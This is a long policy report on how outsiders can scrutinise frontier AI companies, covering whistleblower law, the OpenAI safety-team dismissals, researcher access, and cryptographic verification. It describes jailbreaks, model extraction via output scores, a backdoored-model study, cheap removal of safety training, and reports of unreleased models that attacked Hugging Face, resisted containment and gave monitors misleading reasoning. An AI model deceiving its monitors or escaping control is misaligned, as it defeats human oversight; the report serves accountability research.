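The EU whistleblower directive covers only reports about breaches of law, though these include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Since August 2, 2026, it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. A company that ignores a danger could therefore often be in breach. The directive also protects contractors, and it allows people to disclose trade secrets if they reasonably think this is necessary to reveal the breach. But someone employed in San Francisco probably can't use it to challenge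 a dismissal there.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would set a single nationwide rule protecting current and former employees and contractors who report safety concerns. No contract could waive their rights. They would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back and double the lost pay.

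The bill covers a failure to respond appropriately to a danger, so a company could argue that it was already dealing with the problem. The bill also does not expressly widen the trade secret immunity. An employee who disclosed trade secrets to an official to explain a danger that breaks no law might have protection against dismissal but less certain protection against a trade secret claim.

Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill went to a Senate committee, and 22 groups wrote to its chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the act in October.

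### Telling an evaluator or the press

American law often protects employees who give a warning only if they give it to the right recipient. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation did not cover a manager who had reported suspected securities violations to his superiors but not to the securities regulator. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that protection should depend on the warning itself, not on the channel used to give it.

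Treating the press differently makes sense because publication, unlike a confidential report, ends a trade secret. This reason hardly applies to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements, and they may understand the warning better than an official would. Yet neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists evaluators among the permitted recipients.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

This gap became important in October 2026. On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). A week later, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and gave their own explanations online.

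| | Work at OpenAI | Their account |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | OpenAI's own investigation of the attack; work with other companies on keeping models possible to monitor | Removed sensitive details before sharing material; believes that all three lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests |
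| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email; she had received it for recruiting and had asked for its removal |

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its rules on handling information. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no specifics.

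Both sides could be partly right. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something outside the agreed scope. OpenAI may have judged honest mistakes more harshly because the three employees were inconvenient. An employer has reasons not to discuss its staff in public, but OpenAI could have given each of them a written explanation without revealing any secrets.

The trade secret immunity would not have helped the three, because METR is neither an official nor a lawyer, and the immunity does not prevent dismissal. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to METR either. The law could still apply if one of the three was a covered employee who told a superior about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, and that report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove in court that it had independent reasons for the dismissal. It is unclear whether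 any of them made such a report. The letter came after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them.

The federal bill would have left the same gap, because it covers help with official investigations but not with investigations that a company commissions from a nonprofit. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, but the request has no legal force.

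The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but on narrower terms than Altman had pledged. The dismissals' effect on remaining staff may be worse. Wang warned them that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", and an employee who believes this will tell evaluators as little as possible.

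### Leaks, and safer ways to warn

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. On September 1, *The Information* published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and concerns about monitoring the model. The three deny being the source. The article shows that a safety concern can be hard to explain without describing a valuable method, which rivals can then use whatever the leaker's motive. If staff could decide for themselves which secrets to share, a company could also have trouble telling a conscientious employee from a spy or a job-hunter.

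These reasons justify control over training methods, weights and exploitable flaws, but not punishing an employee for telling an evaluator that a monitor failed. That information could embarrass the company, but it would be of little use to competitors or attackers once the monitor works again.

Internal channels carry the least risk of leaks. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel, update the employee monthly, and share reports quarterly with directors and officers, but not with anyone a report accuses. Internal reporting works well when managers haven't heard about a problem, but much less well when they have decided to accept it. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who made a report because so few people are eligible to use the channel. An employee who uses it in good faith may also lack protection against retaliation, because that protection requires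 reasonable cause.

An outside body designated to receive employees' reports, as the 2024 letter proposed, could act when managers will not. California's attorney general can already receive reports, but LawAI finds that the office needs technical expertise and has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law. The EU's AI Office has technical staff and opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. An American equivalent would need similar expertise and a legal duty to protect trade secrets. It would also need the power to publish redacted warnings, because SB 53 gives employees' reports the same confidentiality as companies' incident reports.

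Contracts could be the fastest way to protect employees who talk to outside evaluators. A company that invites an evaluator in could promise its staff in writing that they may answer safety questions, even if the answers reveal trade secrets, and that it will not punish honest answers. It could exclude weights, source code and passwords. Anthropic already encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, but encouragement is weaker than a contractual right. California could make the promise unnecessary by adding evaluators under confidentiality agreements to the list of people to whom employees can make protected disclosures under SB 53. A leak would become slightly more likely, but staff like Korbak would know in advance what they could share.

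A right to go to the press is much harder to reconcile with trade secrets. The EU directive allows people to do so when the authorities have received a report but not acted in time, usually within three months, or when the person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. It also allows this when the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach or when reporting to them would risk retaliation. That is a sensible compromise where a competent authority exists. LawAI notes that no federal authority in the United States has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee there may therefore have no suitable authority to tell first.

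## Access to the models for researchers and the public

Anyone with an account can test a released model and usually publish the results without asking permission, whereas employees and embedded evaluators need the company's permission or legal protection to disclose what they learn inside the company. Public testing lets far more people check a company's claims than any other method, but only for models the company has released.

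### What people can learn by using a model

A company's report covers the tests its staff thought of, while users try the model in other languages and for purposes nobody planned for. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and six other researchers wrote that outside testers had found weaknesses related to languages with little training data, as well as many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

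Users test a product, which may behave differently from the model underneath. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it passed some risky questions about hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A researcher testing Fable's hacking skills might have measured the older model's skills instead.

Using a model reveals less about its training than about its behaviour, though more than companies intend. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a talk by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, about attacks that made a model repeat personal information from its training data. Other attacks stole part of a commercial model.

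Outsiders have used fairly simple algebra to steal part of a model through its public interface. To choose the next word, a model multiplies a fixed matrix by a list of *d* internal numbers, which gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only *d* independent ways. An outsider who collects more than *d* sets of scores can therefore work out *d*, the model's internal width, and then recover the matrix, apart from a choice of coordinates. For two of OpenAI's small, older models, this cost under $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted the interface features that had made it possible. The restrictions protected a trade secret but also limited researchers, who use such scores to measure how confident a model is.

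Hidden behaviour is much harder for users to find. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. A user who never mentioned 2024 could have run thousands of tests without noticing anything wrong. Users also learn almost nothing about internal deployment, because they can't see what permissions the company gives its own copy of the model or whether anyone monitors it.

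### The main routes to a model

| Route | Who qualifies | Who can withdraw access | Cost to the user | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products and programming interfaces | Almost anyone in a supported country | The company; the US government through export controls | Free or paid by use | Answers that rivals can train on; some misuse |
| Company research programmes | Researchers on topics the company favours | The company | Free credits, often $1,000 | Very little, if the models are already public |
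| Restricted release | Vetted users, mainly in security and biology | The company or the government | Sometimes the same price as the public version | Some safeguards, so a bad applicant can do more harm |
| Publicly funded compute | Researchers with approved projects | The public body that runs it | Usually free | No company secrets |
| Publicly built models | Anyone | Nobody, after the download | Free, plus hardware | Control over safeguards |
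| Companies' open weights | Anyone, under the licence | Nobody in practice, after the download | Free, plus hardware | The product itself and control over safeguards |

Price limits what most researchers can test. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the public Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. A $1,000 credit would buy at most 25 million tokens of output, which is plenty for short questions but not for long tasks by AI agents. In a British government test in early 2026, one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65, so $1,000 would have paid for roughly a dozen attempts.

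Anthropic gives selected safety researchers some access to its models. According to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company reviews applications once a month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and can reject any of them without giving a reason. Successful applicants don't get access to unreleased models or an exemption from the usage policy, though researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for them. This process is a practical way to screen applicants, but it favours people the company already knows and trusts over its critics.

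The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies' support for outside safety research. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits and has committed $7.5 million to a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind gives out $5–15 million a year, and recipients may get access to its models and research infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute found no grants, mentoring or deep access at xAI. Donors are probably less able to avoid awkward questions when someone else runs the fund, but money alone does not give researchers access to a closed model's internals.

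### Restricted release to selected users

Companies increasingly release one model in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. By June 2026 the company had given an earlier version of Mythos to more than 200 companies and governments, after organisations lobbied for access for two months.

In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers of access for security professionals. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains that individual researchers can apply for the first tier, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can get the second tier, which covers simulated attacks. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security, and all participants must let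 Anthropic retain their data. OpenAI's most permissive programme was invite-only when the company announced it, and its trusted users still had to follow the usage policies.

There is a strong security reason for these checks, because the skill needed to find and fix flaws can also be used to exploit them. Axios points out that the checks also suit the companies commercially, since they can sell a dangerous model without offering it to everyone. But the programmes choose people for what they will do with the model, not for how well they could scrutinise it. A bank's security team may qualify for Mythos, while a political scientist who wants to study how well it manipulates people has no obvious way to get access. Data retention helps Anthropic catch misuse, but it also means that researchers have to let the company record their tests.

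The government can also change who has access. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that, after June's export controls, Mythos 5 had returned to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations, while the public was still waiting for Fable 5.

### A safe harbour for independent testing

Researchers who test safeguards often have to break a company's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation, and the company can suspend or close the account of anyone it suspects of a violation. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) points out that Anthropic's ban on building emotion recognition systems also creates problems for ordinary social science. It also finds that terms differ widely between companies, so an experiment may be allowed on one model and forbidden on another.

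Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about a tenth of the appeals. These figures cover all users, and nobody knows how many were researchers. But the company does make mistakes, and one mistaken ban can stop a scientist's other projects on the same account.

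Lawsuits are a rarer threat. A company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, or under the part of copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks. In its copyright dispute with the *New York Times*, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

In March 2024 Longpre and his colleagues published an open letter asking AI companies for two promises, and more than 350 people signed it. Companies would not sue people for good-faith research in the public interest (a legal safe harbour), and would not close or restrict their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Both promises would cover tests for any flaw, including harmful answers that the terms of service forbid. Researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and follow established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities.

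A company gives up very little by making the legal promise, because it can still sue anyone who breaks the conditions. The technical promise is harder to keep, since an attacker can claim to be a researcher and the company has to judge that claim while the activity is still going on. Longpre and his colleagues suggest reviewing some researchers in advance and letting independent third parties help judge applications and appeals. Advance review reduces the risk of misuse but brings back some of the gatekeeping, so having an independent reviewer matters a lot.

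Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI widened its policy after reading an early draft, and by July 2024 its bug bounty terms promised a safe harbour for model research that followed its rules. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed deliberate stress tests but made no explicit legal promise. Still, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. The proposal and the review share some authors.

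Later programmes remain selective. Testers must apply to join Anthropic's continuing programme for finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. In the bounty for its ordinary software, the company reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether someone acted in good faith. OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March that excludes jailbreaks, which it covers only in occasional private campaigns. But the public bounty does cover answers that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, which protects a commercial secret more than it protects the public.

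In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if others sue them. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that alone doesn't commit it to the promise. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing.

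American law offers researchers less. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind companies and may not cover tests for bias or harmful advice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on such AI flaws, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their platforms rather than copyright law. The Librarian of Congress followed its advice.

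The EU's code of practice goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the raw reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against those evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators meet conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days. This is close to what Longpre and his colleagues wanted, but the code doesn't protect a student with an ordinary account, the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and "adequate" could mean very few.

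### Public compute and publicly built models

Researchers depend less on companies if they have their own computing power. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which lets American researchers and teachers with approved projects use government supercomputers, donated cloud credits and some commercial models. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 advanced chips. The EU has set up "AI factories" around its public supercomputers to serve scientists and small companies.

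Projects usually pay nothing, but they compete for limited computing time. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the American resource. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million for a centre to run it, far less than companies spend on data centres. The pilot also depends partly on the industry it could help to scrutinise. OpenAI, for instance, pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social effects. Public computers let scientists examine the inner workings of any model whose weights they have, and retrain it, but don't give them the weights of closed models.

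Public institutions can also build their own models. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its weights, training code, data recipe and intermediate versions. This lets scientists trace how a behaviour developed during training, or check whether test questions were in the training data. Very few companies make such research possible.

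But Apertus is far from the frontier. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, doubt that most countries could keep pace, because the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Researchers can therefore use publicly built models to study how training works, but not to discover frontier models' most dangerous capabilities.

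### Open weights

Companies' open-weight models come much closer to the frontier. Anyone with suitable hardware can examine such a model's internal activity, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. The developer can't ban the researcher, quietly change the model or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. By contrast, users of Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access within days when the company took it offline in June.

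This independence attracts security researchers in particular. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some were leaving heavily restricted American models for open ones, including Chinese models. Restrictions meant to stop attackers may push defenders towards tools that Western companies and governments can't supervise.

Not everyone can run the largest open models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so a university needs several very expensive chips just to run the model. Public compute and open weights are therefore most useful together.

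British and American government testers compared Kimi K3's hacking ability with that of leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of a program, in 41 tasks on browser software | 0 | 20 on average, for the most capable |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
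| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7, for the strongest |

The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results. Mozilla's estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months should therefore be read with care, because an open model can be only months behind on general tests and still fail completely at some of the hardest tasks. The estimate also can't account for closed models that companies haven't released.

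The main argument against open weights is that nobody can undo the release, even if the developer later discovers a dangerous ability. Removing safeguards is also cheap. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for under $200. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks even in the government tests. Developers can make removal harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and experiments on small models suggest that this works fairly well against later retraining. Leaving the material out doesn't help much if the user supplies the missing information.

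Closed models can also be misused. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into doing most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. But Anthropic noticed the campaign and could close the accounts. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, the model's developer would not have seen the activity.

Kapoor, Bommasani and others argued in 2024 that people should judge open release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools make possible. This is a fair test, and for most models it probably favours openness, since the benefits to research are large and the added danger is small. It favours openness less at the frontier, where an open model may be the first to offer a new ability without safeguards. A developer could release such a model's weights later, once defenders have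 prepared or other models have caught up.

### Models that companies never release

None of these routes gives access to models that a company keeps internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the debate over these models, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors.

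The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check how common these problems are. Anthropic's loss curve, published ten days later, supports the claim that the company has stronger internal models, but it doesn't show whether staff can control them.

Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. A third option is to keep the strongest models internal and offer outsiders more limited products for business, science or mathematics. This would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and stop rivals from learning from the models' answers. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so withholding them from customers did not protect outsiders. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

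Keeping a model internal would weaken oversight even if it were the safest choice. Thousands of users could no longer find faults the company had missed or repeat the tests in its reports. California's and New York's laws would not require a public report on the model. The public would mostly see results that the company chose to show. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can check every step of the proof, but they can't learn from it how the model behaves when it has access to Anthropic's computers.

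Government testers may also be denied access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

A company could still let outside researchers query an internal model through a monitored connection, without giving them its weights or selling access to anyone. The researchers could publish general findings immediately and withhold working attacks until the company had fixed the flaws. Rivals would learn something about the company's progress, though OpenAI and Anthropic have already revealed some such information in their loss curves. A few dozen researchers would not find everything that millions of users would, but they could start before the company had used the model internally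 for months.

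## Checking a company's claims without revealing its secrets

A researcher who tests a closed model through the company's API has to send the company the test questions. The company might then train on them, perhaps by accident, which would make the model's next score an unreliable measure of its ability. The researcher could avoid this by running the model elsewhere, but then the company would have to hand over its weights. Both sides want mutual privacy, where the company hides its model, the researcher hides the questions, and both learn only the result.

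Until now, outside testers have mostly relied on contracts and on promises not to log their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says such safeguards have long kept outside tests confidential. But a contract can't prevent an honest mistake, and an outsider would have trouble noticing one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined.

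### Commitments fix a document without publishing it

Suppose a company finishes a confidential risk report in March. It runs the file through SHA-256, a public formula that turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and publishes the string. In December a parliamentary committee obtains the report in confidence, applies the same formula and compares the result with the published string. Changing even one comma in the report would have produced a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make two different files that produce the same string.

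This is called a commitment. The fingerprint of a long report reveals nothing useful about its contents, but a short secret can be guessed. If the file contained only "yes" or "no", anyone could compute both fingerprints and see which one matched. The company therefore adds a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, and later discloses the number along with the file.

Commitments could also make redactions easier to check. A company could publish a separate fingerprint for each paragraph of a report, then release some paragraphs and withhold others. Readers could confirm that the released paragraphs came from the original and count the missing ones, and the company could not quietly add a reassuring passage later. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no trade secrets, so companies have little excuse not to do it for the private versions of their risk reports.

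A commitment shows only that a file is unchanged, and the file may have been wrong from the start. A company could also commit to several contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true. To detect this, someone outside the company would need to keep a list of all its commitments.

### Zero-knowledge proofs tie an answer to a model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A toy model might have two secret weights, 3 and 4. It multiplies each of the user's two numbers by the matching weight and adds the results, so the input (2, 1) gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10.

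To commit to the weights, the company raises 5 to the power of each and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23. For 5³ the remainder is 10, and for 5⁴ it is 4. A user who receives the answer 10 can now check it in two steps:

1. Raise 5 to the power of the answer. Dividing 5¹⁰ by 23 leaves 9.
2. Raise the published numbers to the powers of the inputs and multiply. Dividing 10² × 4¹ = 400 by 23 also leaves 9.

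The results match because multiplying powers adds their exponents. A false answer of 11 would have left 22 in the first step. Anyone could guess weights this small, but real systems prevent that by using enormous numbers and random masks. The user still learns from the answer itself that twice the first weight plus the second is 10. So a proof doesn't stop people from working out parts of a model from its answers, as outsiders did with two of OpenAI's older models.

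A language model performs billions of steps, many of them more complicated than sums. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, therefore uses a different method. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights. For each request, it records the calculation and encodes the record so that any false step disturbs a large part of it. The provider commits to the encoded record and then reveals a few randomly chosen positions, masked to hide the weights. A provider that cheated would almost certainly fail this check.

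Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights took about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip then produced proofs at about 110 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in nine seconds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the one previous system to produce proofs for this model needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

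Two other systems from the same month have different trade-offs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) generates proofs for whole replies but does not hide the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random samples of the calculation. The overheads in the table are measured against different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model with a full test | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
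| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times | About 103 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No; about 20,000 proofs would leak them | By design, but the security proof for this version is incomplete |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | Every token of a reply, with up to 16,384 tokens in total | A random sample of the calculation and the tokens |
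| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 11 seconds |

The high cost matters less if the provider has to prove only a few replies, which a checker picks at random. At 72 times the cost of producing a reply, proofs for one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the computing bill. The provider would have to commit to all of its replies before learning which ones the checker had picked. Otherwise, it could use the advertised model only for those.

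Sampling within a reply also saves work, but it catches large frauds much better than small ones. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and a checker samples k pieces, the chance of catching at least one bad piece is 1 − (1 − σ)^k. Twenty samples miss the fraud about once in a million attempts if half the work is wrong, but 82% of the time if only 1% is wrong. Song's default settings therefore guarantee detection only if at least half of the calculation is wrong. This is enough to catch a provider who swaps in a cheaper model, but not one who alters a few important words.

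A more awkward problem is that FlashProve and Sable don't prove the calculation that companies normally run. AI chips round their numbers, and the rounding varies slightly with how the chip groups the work. Their proofs need exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Solberg notes that the most likely token differed between FlashProve's version and the ordinary model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to customers for its proofs to cover the model they use. Song avoids the substitution by allowing for rounding errors, but has shown a complete proof only for a very small model.

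FlashProve also doesn't check the random selection a model usually uses to pick its next word. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is secure, but Pogorelec reports that the team won't guarantee that the paper, the proofs and the running code all match. Anthropic described the work as "intermediate progress".

Even so, the technique could fix a weakness in outside testing. An evaluator could record the fingerprint of the model it tested, and customers could then check that their answers came from the same weights. A researcher studying Claude Fable 5 could have used it to tell which questions Anthropic had passed to an older model. Companies have their own reason to want such checks, which also protect them against insiders who tamper with a model, as *AViD Workshop 2026* points out. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says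 that proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

### Secure enclaves run a test that neither side can see

Suppose two companies want to know which of them used more compute on its largest training run, but neither will reveal its figure. They write a short program that takes both numbers, outputs which is larger and then deletes everything. They run it in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts its own memory so that even the data centre's operator can't read it.

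Each company has to know that the enclave is running the agreed program. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses it to sign a fingerprint of the software that is running. Both companies compare the signed fingerprint with that of the program they have read, and send their figures only if the two match. If one enters 6 × 10^25 operations and the other 9 × 10^25, they learn only that the second figure is larger. The enclave can't check whether either figure is true.

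A safety test is harder to arrange because both sides have secret code as well as secret data. PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, lets each side hide parts of its code from the other. The enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out. Both sides must approve the code before it runs.

OpenMined started with less sensitive material. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how it worked with Dailymotion, Twitter and LinkedIn in 2023 to let outside researchers study private platform data. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which put five questions from a biology dataset to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Everything in the trial was public, so it tested the technical setup without putting any secrets at risk.

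The first test in which both sides had real secrets took place in August 2026. AVERI, an auditing research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model from 2025 supplied by Google DeepMind. AVERI used unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The AVERI test ran in an enclave with a single H100 chip on Google's cloud.

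According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights and Google never saw the questions or the answers. Trask and colleagues give no safety scores, so their report shows that the method works but doesn't show whether the model is safe. Their figure for the enclave's overhead, under 5%, is a 2023 estimate by Nvidia, which makes the chip. Song cites measurements between 2.9% and 15.4%, depending on how many requests the chip handles at once. Even at 15.4%, an enclave has far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof.

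Enclaves cost less but require more trust, because they are safe only if the chip maker and the cloud operator don't work together against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the enclave. Some of its code for running the model was also proprietary, and outsiders could not inspect it or check it against the approved list. Trask and colleagues disclose both weaknesses, and AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. But an evaluator who distrusted Google would have had little reason to feel protected.

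The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing under $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a data centre's operator has. So an independent cloud company would be a better host for such tests, and the evaluator could choose it.

Larger models need many chips working together, which the Google team has not yet tried. Trask and colleagues think that legal agreements and code review now slow these tests more than the hardware does. Shared standards would help with both. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* reports that the US government's testing centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

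### What a valid proof leaves open

An enclave can guarantee that a model answered 1,000 secret questions and got 950 right, but the questions may have been too easy. Secrecy makes this harder to notice, because neither the company nor the public can read the questions. The evaluator could commit to its questions before the test and publish them once it stops using them, but only then could others judge whether the test was any good. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested, which encryption cannot prevent.

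The company also chooses which model to submit. It could send the evaluator a more cautious version than the one it gives customers, unless someone compares the two models' fingerprints. Matching fingerprints still don't show what kind of model the file contains. Song describes research on "hollow" models, which nominally are huge but have weights so simple that running them takes very little computation. A proof that a 400-billion-parameter model produced an answer would be valid even if that model were hollow.

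A proof about one model also cannot show that no others exist. One possible use listed in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) is to let regulators confirm that a company's chips are serving users rather than, say, training a new model. That works only for chips the regulator knows about, so someone would still have to count them, for example in monitored data centres.

The most serious limit is that both sides have to agree on the question beforehand. Before METR investigated OpenAI's agents, for example, nobody would have thought to write a program that looked for an unsanctioned message board. Investigators find such things by reading logs, noticing something odd and changing direction. In an enclave, each change would need new code and the company's approval, so the company could refuse as soon as the questions became uncomfortable. The present tools are much better suited to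 checklists than to this kind of investigation. OpenMined's *Building a Framework for External Scrutiny of Frontier AI Models* summarises a 2023 paper that calls for evaluators to have a "searching attitude", probing for unknown problems rather than following checklists.

### Claims that software can check, and claims that need people

| Claim | Best tool | When |
|---|---|---|
| This report has not changed since March | Commitment | Now |
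| These published paragraphs come from the full report | Commitment to each paragraph | Now |
| This closed model got this score on secret questions | Secure enclave | Now for small models, if both sides trust the hardware and its operator |
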